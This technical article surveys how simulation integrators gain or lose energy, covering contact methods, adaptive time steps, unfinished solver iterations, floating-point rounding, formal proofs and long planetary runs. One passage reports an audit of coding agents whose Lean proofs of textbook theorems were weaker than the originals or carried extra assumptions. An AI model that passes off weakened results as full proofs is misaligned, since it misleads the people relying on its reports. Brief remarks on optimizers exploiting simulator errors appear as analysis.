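λ ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, λs = 0

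so a contact pushes only if the bodies are not separating at the end of the step. Let M be the mass matrix. The contact impulses are M(u − u*), and their product with u is the sum of all λs, which is zero, plus the friction terms. Friction opposes the new sliding velocity, so those terms cannot be positive. It follows that

½u·Mu ≤ ½u*·Mu* − ½(u − u*)·M(u − u*)

Contact therefore never adds kinetic energy, at any step size and for any number of contacts, even with friction. The proof assumes an exact solution and no rebound. If the program adds Newton's restitution law, Kane's example applies again. The inequality also does not cover errors in the motion between contacts, which depend on how the program calculates u*.

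A ball needs some restitution to bounce. One way to include it without creating energy is to calculate a frictionless rebound first and then let friction remove energy. On Kane's pendulum, this order reduces the energy from 0.278 to 0.195 joules, but the tip rebounds at 0.089 metres per second instead of the 0.134 required by the coefficient of restitution.

The timing of contacts is also inexact. A ball falling at 5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it may stop that far from the correct height. The program must then correct any overlap, which can add energy, as correcting a joint error can.

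Solving for friction and normal impulses together is difficult, and the solution need not be unique. In 2006, Mihai Anitescu proposed a convex version of the problem that solvers handle reliably. It preserves the energy inequality but distorts sliding. A body sliding at speed r settles at a height of about hμr above the surface, where h is the time step and μ is the friction coefficient. For h = 0.01 s, μ = 0.5 and r = 1 m/s, the body slides 5 millimetres above the floor while friction still acts on it.

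### Conserving energy through a collision

Another remedy can be drawn from Simo's energy-momentum method, which Gebhardt and colleagues follow in contact mechanics. For the mass on the penalty wall, the potential U is ½kx² inside the wall and zero outside. If the program takes the contact force from the discrete gradient of U, the wall returns exactly the energy it absorbed, regardless of when the mass arrives. The program must again solve an equation at every step. In the step that first reaches the wall, the force acts from the start of the step, when the mass may still be as much as hv away. A controller can no longer gain energy by timing the impact, but every bounce is lossless unless the model includes a separate damping law.

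Tod Laursen and Vikas Chawla published an energy-conserving method for frictionless contact between elastic bodies in 1997. To conserve energy, it imposes the contact condition on the rate at which the gap between the bodies changes instead of on the gap itself, which allows small overlaps. In 2002, Laursen and Gordon Love published a method that prevents these overlaps and then corrects the velocities after the main solve, so that it still conserves energy and momentum exactly when there is no friction. The correction adds little computation to an implicit step.

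In 2003, Razvan Fetecau and colleagues extended variational integrators to collisions by making the time of impact an unknown in the discrete action. Sharma and colleagues explain that the underlying theory treats both time and position as functions of another parameter, which restores the smoothness the calculation needs. The action must be stationary with respect to the impact time, so the discrete energy is the same just before and just after the impact. It must also be stationary with respect to the impact position along the surface, which conserves momentum in that direction. The method is symplectic through frictionless elastic collisions.

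The drawback is that the program must find every impact. A ball dropped from 1 metre with a restitution coefficient of 0.5 makes infinitely many bounces in the first 1.36 seconds, so a program that locates each one never gets past that moment. The program has to switch to a separate rule for resting contact, and the proof does not cover the switch.

### Layers, barriers and forces at a distance

In 2009, David Harmon and colleagues replaced the single penalty spring with a series of layers. Each layer is closer to the surface and stiffer than the last, and has its own fixed step size. A faster body passes through more layers before it turns back, and because the layers together can absorb any finite energy, bodies never pass through each other. The method also conserves momentum, and its energy behaved well in long simulations. But every layer begins with a kink, and the calculation for the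 single spring suggests that a body arriving at the right moment could still gain a little energy from each layer. The inner layers need very short steps, so hard impacts take a lot of computation. Bodies also start to repel each other before they touch.

Minchen Li and colleagues used a smooth barrier instead in *Incremental Potential Contact* (2020). If the gap s is smaller than a chosen distance a, the contact energy is proportional to

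−(s − a)² ln(s/a)

The barrier grows without limit as the gap between two surfaces closes. Each step minimizes a function that combines inertia, elastic energy and the barrier. The program checks the whole path of every trial movement for collisions, so no accepted state contains an overlap, even if the solver stops early. The drawback is that every step requires solving a large optimization problem.

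The barrier guarantees that bodies stay separated, but not that their energy is correct. The method usually advances with implicit Euler, which damps the rebound. On the penalty wall with k = 10,000 and h = 0.002, implicit Euler returns only 54 percent of the energy of a lossless bounce, and this share changes with the step size. A resting body hovers at a gap smaller than a, where the barrier supports its weight. The method also smooths static friction into a force that depends on speed, so a block that should stay still on a slope creeps down it.

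### Friction in variational schemes and contact planning

More recent variational schemes include friction without searching for the time of each impact. Rojas-Quintero and colleagues cite one that combines a family of higher-order variational integrators with event capturing, which handles an impact within the time step where it occurs. Such schemes keep their high order in smooth motion but are less accurate in a step with an impact, because the velocity jumps at an unknown moment during that step.

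Contact-implicit planning places similar equations inside a trajectory optimizer. Michael Posa, Cecilia Cantu and Russ Tedrake published an influential version in 2014, and Zachary Manchester and colleagues built one on variational integrators in 2019. The optimizer treats the contact forces as unknowns and determines when each foot touches the ground. The contact force f and the gap s must satisfy f ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and fs = 0. If a plan satisfies these constraints exactly, no contact force acts across a gap at the grid points, but when a foot lands during a time step, the force can act from the start of that step. The variational version also keeps the momentum balance exact between contacts. Neither version guarantees that the solver will find a feasible plan, or the best one.

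The condition fs = 0 is difficult to solve numerically, so solvers often replace it with fs ≤ ε for a small ε. This permits a force f of up to ε/s across an open gap s. The planner can set the force to zero while the foot comes down and to its limit while the foot goes up. The ground then does work of ε ln(s₂/s₁) as the gap grows from s₁ to s₂. With ε = 0.01 joules, lifting a foot from a tenth of a millimetre to 10 centimetres adds about 0.07 joules of spurious energy. Planners usually reduce ε as the solution improves, which reduces the spurious energy in proportion.

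## Variable time steps and unfinished solves

The energy bound for symplectic methods assumes a constant step size and exact solutions to any implicit equations. Working software often breaks both assumptions. It shortens the step when bodies come close, because keeping the step short enough for the closest approach at all times would waste computation. It also stops equation solvers early to save time.

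### How a changing step adds energy

Each step size h has its own modified Hamiltonian, so a program that changes h starts to conserve a different function, at the value that function has when the step changes. On the spring, Störmer–Verlet conserves p² + k(1 − h²k/4)q². If a unit mass with w = 10 starts from rest and h = 0.01 seconds, its computed energy is 0.25 percent too low whenever it passes the centre. If the program switches to a much smaller step at that moment, that error remains for the rest of the run. If it switches at a turning point, the energy stays correct.

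*Decreasing Computing Time with Symplectic Correctors in Adaptive Timestepping Routines* (2010) shows a change of step size in an orbit simulation. Halving the step after 10,000 years greatly reduced the energy error, but from then on the program was modelling a slightly different system.

A single switch does limited harm, but repeated switches can add up. Suppose the program uses h = 0.01 whenever the mass moves outwards and h = 0.002 whenever it moves inwards. For these steps, the factor 1 − h²k/4 is 0.9975 and 0.9999. A mass that leaves the centre with momentum p₀ turns back where kq² = p₀²/0.9975, and it returns to the centre with

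p² = 0.9999 kq² ≈ 1.0024 p₀²

The energy grows by 0.24 percent in every half oscillation. After 100 oscillations, or about a minute, it is 1.6 times its initial value. The opposite rule would remove energy at the same rate.

Smaller steps slow this growth but cannot rule it out. *Variable Step Size Destabilizes the Störmer/Leapfrog/Verlet Method* (Skeel, 1993) proves that no upper limit on hw guarantees stability once the step varies, even if the program also limits the ratio between successive steps. The proof uses the same pattern as the example, with some steps of one size followed by some of another, together covering half an oscillation.

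Coarser steps can fail much faster. If the program alternates between steps of 0.12 and 0.16 seconds on this spring, both are below the stability limit of 0.2 seconds, but the energy soon grows by 74 percent with every pair of steps. Piché (1998), in *On the Parametric Instability Caused by Step Size Variation in Runge-Kutta-Nyström Methods*, explains this as a resonance. If the step size varies slightly in a cycle of n steps, the smallest average step at which the energy can grow is given by

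hw = 2 sin(π/2n)

This is 1.41 for a cycle of two steps and 0.52 for six, and approaches zero as the cycle gets longer. If the step size depends on the state of an oscillating system, it repeats with the oscillation, so it can easily have a resonant period.

Piché also proves that the implicit midpoint rule stays stable on linear springs for any sequence of steps. This result does not extend to nonlinear problems. Skeel cites experiments in which an implicit fourth-order method with the same stability on linear springs lost accuracy when the step varied.

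A controller influences the state, so in an adaptive simulator it also influences the step size. In one reported exploit, an optimizer enlarged its own time step directly.

### Tests on eccentric orbits

Ordinary step-size control destroys the long-run advantages of symplectic methods. Hairer and Söderlind (2005), in *Explicit, Time Reversible, Adaptive Step Size Control*, credit Brett Gladman, Martin Duncan and Jeff Candy, and also Mari Paz Calvo and Jesús María Sanz-Serna, with first observing this in the early 1990s. Lee, Duncan and Levison later simulated an orbit of eccentricity 0.5, on which a planet's greatest distance from the sun is three times its smallest, in *Variable Timestep Integrators for Long-Term Orbital Integrations*. With 4,000 equal steps per orbit, Störmer–Verlet showed no energy drift. They then made each step proportional to r^(3/2), where r is the planet's distance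 from the sun at the start of the step, and used nearly the same number of steps per orbit. The energy error was smaller at first, but it drifted linearly.

The drift arises because the rule sets each step's size using only the planet's position at the start of that step. An inward step starts farther out than it ends, so it is slightly too long, while an outward step starts closer in and is slightly too short. The planet crosses the same region with different step sizes in the two directions, so the errors do not quite cancel.

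Such a rule also breaks symplecticity, even if the program computes the exact motion within each step. If two states on the same path are separated by a short time δ, and the step size grows along the path at the rate ḣ, the later state moves forward by ḣδ more than the earlier one. Their separation becomes δ(1 + ḣ), and the area of a small patch of states also grows by the factor 1 + ḣ. Skeel and Gear (1992) proved in *Does variable step size ruin a symplectic integrator?* that the simplest form of symplecticity is lost when the step varies.

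We could formally restore symplecticity by calculating the step sizes for one orbit and reusing them for all its neighbours. Lee and colleagues tried this on orbits whose eccentricity differed by 0.005, and the neighbours' energy errors grew even faster. In practice, bodies also get steps chosen for another orbit when they all share one step size, because the pair in the closest encounter determines it.

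The damage is not always large. *Variational Integrators for the Gravitational N-Body Problem* compares a variational integrator over many orbits with a constant step, an ordinary adaptive step, and steps that can differ only by powers of two. The ordinary adaptive version was not symplectic, but its energy error was only slightly larger than the others'. But *Should N-body integrators be symplectic everywhere in phase space?* (2019) finds that small violations can matter. In its tests of integrators that shift between two methods during each orbit, the fully symplectic versions showed no clear drift over 1,000 periods, while versions that lost symplecticity at just two points had erratic energy errors.

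Restricting the step size to a few fixed values keeps each step symplectic except where the program switches between them. The choice of where to switch also matters. The spring that uses one step size when moving outwards and another when moving inwards is symplectic except at the switches, yet its energy grows without limit.

### Choosing the step symmetrically in time

Piet Hut, Jun Makino and Steve McMillan proposed in 1995 that the step size should depend equally on the states at both ends of the step:

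h = ½[s(old state) + s(new state)]

where s is the preferred step size at a given state. A simulation that runs backwards then uses the same steps, so what the energy gains on the way in it loses on the way out. Lee and colleagues found that this usually reduced the drift to negligible levels. But the new state depends on h, so the program has to repeat each step until the two agree, which can make the method considerably slower. It also did nothing for neighbouring orbits that reused another orbit's steps.

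Hairer and Stoffer (1997) explained the improvement with backward error analysis. A time-symmetric method with such a step rule follows a modified equation that is itself reversible, meaning the system retraces its path when all velocities are reversed.

Hairer and Söderlind removed the need for iteration. They store a step density ρ, update it to ρ′ before each step, and calculate the step size from the new value:

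ρ′ = ρ + εG  
h = ε/ρ′

Here ε sets the overall accuracy, and G depends only on the current state. Choosing G = −(3/2) p·q/|q|² makes h proportional to r^(3/2). If time runs backwards, ρ and ρ′ change places and G changes sign, so the rule gives the same steps.

They tested the step-size rule with Störmer–Verlet on an orbit of eccentricity 0.8, with ε = 0.005. The energy error stayed bounded and was proportional to ε², and the position error grew linearly, as with constant steps. On this orbit the step size varies by a factor of 27. The rule takes about 135 steps per revolution, while a constant step equal to the smallest one would take about 1,260.

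Their theorem covers regular motion whose frequencies avoid near-resonances, and they note that it does not apply directly to this orbit. For chaotic motion, they report only limited experiments, which went well. The theory also requires the exact motion to be reversible, so it excludes viscous friction and therefore most robots.

### Rescaling time and splitting forces

A program can instead vary the step while using a constant step in a different time variable, τ. Let g be the desired rate dt/dτ at each state, and let E₀ be the energy at the start. Define

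K = g(H − E₀)

Differentiating K gives

dq/dτ = g ∂H/∂p + (H − E₀) ∂g/∂p

and a similar equation for p. On the exact motion H equals E₀, so the last term vanishes and the system follows its usual path at g times its usual rate. K is itself a Hamiltonian, so a symplectic method with a constant step in τ regains the full theorem. Hairer (1997), in *Variable time step integration with symplectic methods*, gave such a construction, and Reich found it independently. The drawback is that K is no longer the sum of a kinetic and a potential part, so Störmer–Verlet becomes implicit.

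*A class of symplectic integrators with adaptive timestep for separable Hamiltonian systems* avoids the implicit equations by making the step depend only on the potential energy. With steps proportional to r^(3/2), the energy error oscillated without growing over 20,000 orbits. With steps proportional to r, the method preserves the energy, angular momentum and orientation of a two-body orbit exactly, with errors only in the timing.

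*Time-step adaptivity in variational integrators with application to contact problems* (Modin and Führer, 2006) develops a similar rescaling of time for variational integrators, which keeps them symplectic and momentum-preserving. The paper applies it to systems of several bodies in contact.

Lee and colleagues preferred to split the force. They divided the space around the sun into shells and gave each shell its own part of the force, applied with its own fixed step. Harmon's contact layers use the same idea. Only the part with the longest step acts on a planet far from the sun, and parts with shorter steps begin to act as it moves inwards. The method is symplectic and time-symmetric, and its energy did not drift. Its largest error was almost the same for two orbits whose closest distances to the sun differed by a factor of 1,000. But the parts of the force must fade smoothly at the shell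 boundaries, and someone has to choose the shells in advance.

### The energy error of an unfinished solve

Implicit methods have a separate problem, because a solver never satisfies their equations perfectly. The discrete gradient method requires Y = y + hJG. If the solver stops early, the accepted state misses this by a residual r:

Y = y + hJG + r

The energy proof then gives

H(Y) − H(y) = G·(hJG + r) = G·r

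Since G is close to ∇H, the energy error is roughly ∇H·r. The same term appears in the power balance when the machine has motors and friction.

For the quartic spring's first step, with h = 0.5, stopping after one, two, three or four rounds of substitution changes the energy by +8.6, −1.1, +0.19 or −0.03 percent, respectively. Even the smallest of these errors could add up over the many steps of a simulation.

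On a linear spring we can calculate the long-run effect exactly. Suppose the program uses the implicit midpoint rule, begins each step by guessing that the mass stays where it is, and always stops after m rounds of substitution. Multiplying out the rounds shows that each step multiplies areas by

1 − 2(−h²w²/4)ᵐ

Apart from fluctuations within each oscillation, the energy changes by the same factor. The table shows the energy as a multiple of its initial value for h = 0.01 seconds.

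| Rounds per step | w = 10, after 1 s | w = 10, after 1,000 s | w = 100, after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 4 × 10²¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.29 | 0.000002 |
| 3 | 1.000003 | 1.003 | 22 |
| 4 | 1.000000 | 0.99999 | 0.46 |
| Exact solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An odd number of rounds adds energy and an even number removes it. Because the sign is the same at every step, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps while the errors are small. An error of one part in 10⁸ per step adds up to 1 percent after a million steps. If the signs were random and independent, the total would typically grow only with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 0.001 percent. A solver that uses the same starting guess and the same number of rounds every time is likely to produce errors with a consistent sign.

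Each extra round reduces the error by a factor of 400 for the slow spring but only by a factor of 4 for the stiff one. Above hw = 2, more rounds make the result worse, although the midpoint rule itself is stable at any step size. A better solver, such as Newton's method, avoids this on a linear spring but can still fail on harder problems. *Linear multistep methods for integrating reversible differential equations* omits the implicit methods at large steps from its plots of energy error for an orbit because they did not converge. Even a solver that converges fully leaves rounding error.

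### Fixed iteration limits

A simulator that displays 60 frames per second has under 17 milliseconds to compute each one. Solving to a fixed tolerance can take longer than that. Limiting the number of solver iterations makes the computing time predictable but leaves the residual uncontrolled. The residual is then largest in the hardest situations, such as stiff contacts, fast spins and long chains of joints. The fast-spinning plate solved with Catto's single Newton iteration and Seabra and colleagues' 500-capsule chain both gained energy under such limits. The same state and starting guess produce the same residual, so an optimizer that finds a state where the error improves its score can exploit that error repeatedly.

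Methods that remove energy tolerate small residuals better than methods that conserve it exactly. Implicit Euler removes about 1 percent of the slow spring's energy at every step, so the energy still falls if the residual adds less than that. Moreau's contact method has a similar margin. The proof that its energy cannot rise assumes that the contact impulse λ times the separation speed s is zero. An unfinished solve can leave λs positive where a contact still pushes bodies that are already separating. The energy rises only if the sum of these terms exceeds what the impact and friction remove.

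Whether an unfinished solve conserves momentum depends on the solver. If every iteration applies equal and opposite impulses, total linear momentum is conserved exactly no matter when the solver stops. LaBudde and Greenspan's rule can lose angular momentum if stopped early, because the force may point along the midpoint vector from an earlier guess instead of the accepted one.

A guarantee proved for each step separately holds for any sequence of step sizes. But the proof that symplectic methods keep the energy error bounded needs the same modified Hamiltonian throughout the run, and the modified Hamiltonian depends on the step size.

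| Guarantee | Step size depends on the state | Solver stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded energy error of a symplectic method | Fails unless the step rule has special structure | Energy can drift at a rate set by the residual |
| Exact energy or power balance from a discrete gradient | Holds | Error of G·r in each step |
| Exact momentum from symmetry | Holds | Depends on the solver |
| No energy gain, as with implicit Euler on a spring or Moreau's contact method | Holds | Holds while the residual adds less energy than the method removes |

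## Rounding error and machine-checked proofs

Even with a constant step and a fully solved equation, an integrator's results deviate slightly from its theorem, because the theorem is about real numbers and the program uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits (about 16 decimal digits). Single precision, common in simulators that run on graphics processors, keeps 24 binary digits (about 7 decimal digits).

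### One addition

Suppose a program simulates a hoist in single precision, with a time step of h = 0.001 seconds, and the load is 100 metres above the origin. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 100 are about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so the program can only move the load in jumps of about 7.6 micrometres. If the hoist lifts at 3 millimetres per second, each step should add 3 micrometres. This is less than half a jump, so the sum rounds back to 100 and the load never moves. At 4 millimetres per second, the 4 micrometres added in each step round up to a full jump, so the load rises at about 7.6 millimetres per second.

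If the program calculates the motor's work as force times velocity, the load now gains almost twice as much potential energy as the motor supplies. An optimizer could lower the load quickly, when rounding hardly matters, recover the surplus and repeat the cycle. In double precision the jumps are about 10⁻¹⁴ metres, and the effect is negligible at these speeds.

### Brouwer's law

The hoist's rounding errors all have the same sign. Like solver errors, rounding errors with random signs would typically add up, after N steps, to only √N times the error of one step. This square-root growth is called Brouwer's law, after the astronomer Dirk Brouwer, who published on it in 1937.

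Rounding changes a number by at most half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. This is up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the number in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. If every step changes the energy by that fraction of its initial value, and always in the same direction, the error after a billion steps is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ of the initial energy in double precision and 60 times the initial energy in single precision.

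| Signs of the errors | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.19 percent |
| Always the same | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 60 times the initial energy |

These figures are rough, because a real step contains many roundings and a bias is rarely this strong. A billion one-millisecond steps cover eleven and a half days, while a ten-second robot trial has only 10,000 steps and a worst-case error of 0.06 percent in single precision. Accumulated rounding is mainly a problem for long runs, but the hoist gains false energy from its first step.

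### Compensated summation

William Kahan's compensated summation saves the part of each addition that rounding would discard. Let y be the stored value, x the amount to add and e the remainder from earlier steps. The program computes

a = x + e  
Y = y + a  
e′ = a − (Y − y)

and keeps both Y and the new remainder e′. On the hoist at 3 millimetres per second, the first step leaves the load at 100 metres and saves 3 micrometres. The second step tries to add 6, moves the load by 7.6 and saves −1.6. On average, the load now rises at the right speed.

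*Reducing and monitoring round-off error propagation for symplectic implicit Runge-Kutta schemes* (2017) describes this algorithm for the final addition of each step. According to *Tuning symplectic integrators is easy and worthwhile* (2021), the algorithm reduces rounding error, multiplying it by the ratio of the increment's size to the state's size, and adds almost no computation. The 2021 paper also notes that errors in momenta that exact arithmetic would conserve often grow in proportion to time, which is a sign of biased rounding. A guarantee that momentum is conserved exactly therefore also depends on the arithmetic.

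### A hidden bias in implicit methods

In *Achieving Brouwer's Law with Implicit Runge–Kutta Methods*, Hairer, McLachlan and Razakarivony (2008) tested whether standard programs follow Brouwer's law. They used the Hénon–Heiles model, a chaotic system with two positions and two momenta. Their steps were short enough to keep the methods' own energy error to about 10⁻¹⁸, so almost all the visible error came from rounding. Both of their eighth-order methods used compensated summation.

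The explicit method, composed of Störmer–Verlet steps, followed the law. The implicit Gauss–Legendre method followed it until about time 10,000, after which a steady drift dominated its error. Each step added about 7.5 × 10⁻²¹ to the energy, or 0.0003 of the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. Over the run's 140 million steps, the drift added up to less than one part in 10¹¹ of the energy. In single precision, where the gap is much larger, a drift of the same fraction of the gap per step would change the energy by about 4 percent after a billion steps.

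They traced the drift to two causes. The solver for the implicit equations leaves an error that tends to point in the same direction every time. The method's coefficients are also rounded, and the same rounding errors recur at every step, so the method is no longer exactly symplectic. The Störmer–Verlet composition avoids both problems, because it needs no solver and stays symplectic even with rounded coefficients.

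The remedy for the first cause was to iterate until successive guesses agreed exactly or stopped getting closer, and the remedy for the second was to split each coefficient into an exactly stored number and a small correction. Either change alone still left a linear drift, but together they restored square-root growth and added 17 percent to the computing time. In 1,000 runs of a twelfth-order version from slightly different starting states, the average energy error was close to zero.

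Hairer and colleagues add that the energy error grows as the 3/2 power of time, instead of the square root, if the whole system moves away from the origin. Its positions become larger numbers, so their rounding errors grow too. This matters for simulating vehicles and walking robots.

### Integer integrators that run backwards exactly

Störmer–Verlet is reversible in exact arithmetic, but floating-point addition loses digits that the program cannot recover on the way back. Levesque and Verlet (1993), in *Molecular dynamics and time reversibility*, avoided this loss by storing positions as integers on a very fine grid. Their rule is

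rₙ₊₁ = 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ + [h²F(rₙ)]

where F is the force per unit mass and the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest integer. The program still calculates the force in floating point. On the way back it calculates the same force from the same rₙ, gets the same rounded integer and recovers rₙ₋₁ exactly.

For a spring with h²k = 0.01 and two starting positions of 1000, the rule gives 990, 970 and 940. The exact force terms are −10, −9.9 and −9.7, but all three round to −10. Starting from 940 and 970, the rule goes back through 990, 1000 and 1000.

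Rein and Tamayo (2017) extended the idea to gravity in *JANUS*. Their integrator stores velocities as integers too and combines leapfrog steps into methods of up to tenth order. In one test, 1,000 particles collapsed under their own gravity for 500 steps, and then the program reversed all velocities. After another 500 steps, JANUS restored every coordinate to the last bit, but ordinary leapfrog did not recover the initial state.

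Exact reversibility means that two different states can never lead to the same next state. Ordinary rounding allows this, and Rein and Tamayo point out that it could wrongly turn a chaotic path into a repeating one. But reversibility does not conserve energy. In their 300-million-year simulations of the solar system, the relative energy error grew with the square root of time and reached about 10⁻¹⁰, because the forces still contained rounding errors.

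Exact reversibility does not by itself rule out systematic energy drift, although *Structure of characteristic Lyapunov vectors in anharmonic Hamiltonian lattices* (2010) claims that it does. With h²k = 5, which is beyond the spring's stability limit, two starting positions of 1 lead to −4, 11, −29 and 76. The energy grows without bound, even though no rounding occurs and the program can retrace every step.

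These methods are also unsuitable for most robots. Friction brings bodies with different speeds to rest in the same state, so on a finite grid it has to merge states, which a reversible method cannot do. *An Exact Bitwise Reversible Integrator* (Stam, 2022) describes a different use for reversibility. Some optimizers work backwards through a simulation to calculate how each earlier state affected the result, and a reversible integrator lets them recompute those states exactly.

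### A leapfrog program with a proof

Testing cannot cover every rounding error, and a program may also contain bugs. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Kellison and Appel (2022) used one called Coq (now Rocq) to verify a short C program that applies leapfrog to a unit mass on a spring with w = 1.

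The program starts at position 1 with no momentum and takes 1,000 steps of 1/32 in single precision, which covers about five oscillations. The specification requires the final position and momentum to lie within a stated distance of the exact solution of the differential equation. The proof connects the C code to that equation in three links:

1. The C program performs the same floating-point operations, in the same order, as a short mathematical function. This part of the proof does not involve real numbers at all.
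2. In each step, rounding moves the function's result by at most 1.399 × 10⁻⁷ from the result in real arithmetic.
3. A step in real arithmetic ends within h³, or about 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, of the exact motion from the same state.

Each step can also enlarge an existing error by a factor of at most 1.0000039. The total error is at most 0.0308, of which rounding accounts for only 0.00014. The second link holds only while position and momentum stay below 1.0041, and whether they do depends on the accumulated error. Kellison and Appel therefore prove the limit and the error bound together, step by step.

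The bound is valid but loose. Leapfrog's known frequency error puts the computed mass only about 0.0013 away from the exact solution at the end, less than a twentieth of the proved limit. The theorem limits energy even more loosely. An error of 0.0308 in the state allows an energy error of about 6 percent, whereas leapfrog's exact invariant limits the energy variation to 0.024 percent, apart from rounding.

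The proof doesn't use the fact that leapfrog is symplectic. It allows errors to multiply at every step, so after a million steps the same formula would give an error bound of more than 350 for a mass that only moves between −1 and 1. A machine-checked proof based on the invariant would give useful bounds for far more steps.

Anyone who relies on the result must still trust Coq itself and the formal descriptions of C and floating-point arithmetic. Coq lists 80 axioms that the proof depends on, 74 of them about its built-in numbers. Kellison and Appel expect that handling a different equation or integrator would take substantial new work.

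### Solvers that enclose the true solution

The leapfrog proof covers one program and one starting state, and it adds nothing to the computing time. A validated solver instead calculates a guaranteed error bound during each run. It represents the state as a region, such as a box, and at every step makes the region large enough to contain all effects of rounding and step size. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, in *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*, do this with a general way to bound the error that any Runge–Kutta method makes in one step.

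Such a solver may also have bugs. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, verified one in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used it to certify the computations in Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations, a famous three-variable model, are chaotic.

If an optimizer scored each design by the worst state in the enclosing box, integration error could lower the score but never raise it above the true one. But the boxes grow. On a spring, the exact motion rotates a square of states without enlarging it. If the solver encloses the rotated square in a new upright one at every step, with hw = 0.1, the side grows by 9.5 percent per step and about 300-fold in one oscillation. Better solvers track how the errors in different variables are related, which slows this growth but takes more computation.

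In chaotic motion, no solver can keep the boxes small for long, so researchers often rely on long-run averages instead of single paths. Why these averages are usually correct is an open problem, according to Corless (2025) in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*.

### Recent formal proofs

It is unclear whether anyone has proved symplecticity, or a guarantee about energy, for an integrator in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The nearest result from 2025 uses computer algebra instead. In *Mechanical Proving the Symplecticity of Partitioned Runge–Kutta Methods*, Zhang (2025) treats the area condition as a polynomial and uses Maple to simplify the area error to zero, given the method's equations and the known conditions on its coefficients.

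For single-stage methods, those conditions reduce to a + â = 1, where a and â are the fractions of the step's change that the method adds to the momentum and the position before it evaluates the equations of motion. Semi-implicit Euler (1 + 0) and the midpoint rule (½ + ½) meet this condition, but explicit Euler (0 + 0) and implicit Euler (1 + 1) do not. Zhang worked out the two-stage case for one position and one momentum. The proof depends on Maple being correct, and it covers the method's formulas in exact arithmetic, not a program.

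Work in proof assistants has focused on accuracy and convergence. *Fyan* (2026) describes a Lean library that includes proofs that implicit Euler and the trapezoidal rule converge. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (Wang and Mischaikow, 2026) turns a numerical approximation into a proof that a true solution exists nearby. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster, 2025) verifies the method of repeated substitution, which many implicit integrators use to solve their equations. The verified version handles one unknown, uses exact arithmetic, and took 1,111 lines of Isabelle.

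AI systems now write many such proofs, so it is important to check exactly what each theorem states. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), coding agents translated a textbook on differential equation solvers into Lean. The agents fully proved 84 of its 175 statements, and Lean accepted the proofs. But an audit found theorems that were weaker than the originals. One result in the book holds for matrices of any size, while the Lean version covered only sizes one to seven. Other Lean versions had extra assumptions. An energy theorem for a simulator could be weakened in the same way, for example by assuming that the solver always converges.

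### From an oscillator to a contact engine

A robot simulator breaks several assumptions of the leapfrog proof. The proof compares each step with a smooth exact motion, but impacts make velocities jump. It also relies on a small bound on how much one step can magnify an error, but when a box lands on its edge, a rounding error can determine which way it falls. Finally, the proof covers a single undisturbed run, while a controller can steer the simulation into any reachable state.

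Parallel computing adds another difficulty, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Suppose two opposite forces of 1,000 newtons and a third of 0.00001 newtons act on a body. In single precision, adding the large forces first gives 0.00001, but adding the small force to a large one first gives zero. If parallel threads add contact forces in whatever order they finish, two runs from the same state can differ. The first link of the leapfrog proof requires a fixed order, so a proof for such an engine would have to cover every possible order.

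A theorem about a single step would be a more realistic goal. The power balance of a discrete gradient method and the energy inequality of Moreau's contact method hold for any starting state, without reference to the exact motion. A machine-checked version would also need to bound the energy that rounding and stopping the solver before it fully converges can add in one step.

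## Long use in astronomy and molecular dynamics

A simulation of the solar system over five billion years takes about 300 billion steps with a time step of six days. Astronomers have used symplectic methods for such runs since the 1990s, and chemists have used Störmer–Verlet since 1967.

### Kepler orbits with small kicks

In 1991, Jack Wisdom and Matthew Holman published the method that made the longest planetary simulations practical. Störmer–Verlet applies the sun's pull on a planet as a series of kicks. With a 6-day step, a computed planet on a circular orbit with Mercury's 88-day period runs about 0.8 percent fast, so after 31 years it is a whole revolution ahead.

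Wisdom and Holman split the energy differently. Their first part contains each planet's kinetic energy and the sun's gravity, which together make the planet move in an ellipse. The second contains the planets' pulls on one another, which are roughly a thousand times weaker than the sun's. Each step moves every planet along its ellipse for half the time step, changes its velocity to account for the other planets' pulls, and moves it along its new ellipse for the other half. The program can compute the elliptical motion to machine precision, so a planet with no neighbours would follow its correct orbit at any step size.

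Like Störmer–Verlet, the Wisdom–Holman method is symplectic. *On the accuracy of symplectic integrators for secularly evolving planetary systems* (Rein, Brown and Tamayo, 2019) gives the two leading errors in its modified Hamiltonian as εh² and ε²h² in size, where ε is the strength of the planets' mutual pulls relative to the sun's and h is the step size. Störmer–Verlet's error lacks the factor ε. With ε near 0.001, the Wisdom–Holman error is about a thousand times smaller at the same step size, or the step can be about thirty times longer for the same error. The step must still be short enough to resolve Mercury's orbit, in practice under about ten days.

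Later versions add symplectic correctors, which remove the larger error term by converting the state to slightly different variables. The program converts back only when it needs output, so the correction takes almost no extra time.

### Five billion years of planetary motion

In 2009 Jacques Laskar and Mickael Gastineau of the Paris Observatory published 2,501 simulations of the solar system's next five billion years, each starting from a slightly different state that agreed with observations. They used a higher-order relative of the Wisdom–Holman method with a step of 9.13 days, which they shortened when Mercury's eccentricity rose above 0.4. Each simulation took nearly four months, and the whole set used 7 million processor hours, according to IMCCE's *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009). In about 1 percent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for a collision with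 Venus or the sun. In one run, all the inner planets' orbits became unstable after about 3.3 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau followed 201 variants from that point, and Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them.

These results are statistical because the solar system is chaotic. Two runs that differ only in rounding become unrelated within about 100 million years (Hippke 2026, *Mean-element Parareal*), so no run can predict where the Earth will be in a billion years. The useful result is the share of runs in which Mercury becomes unstable, and a good integrator should give the same share at different step sizes.

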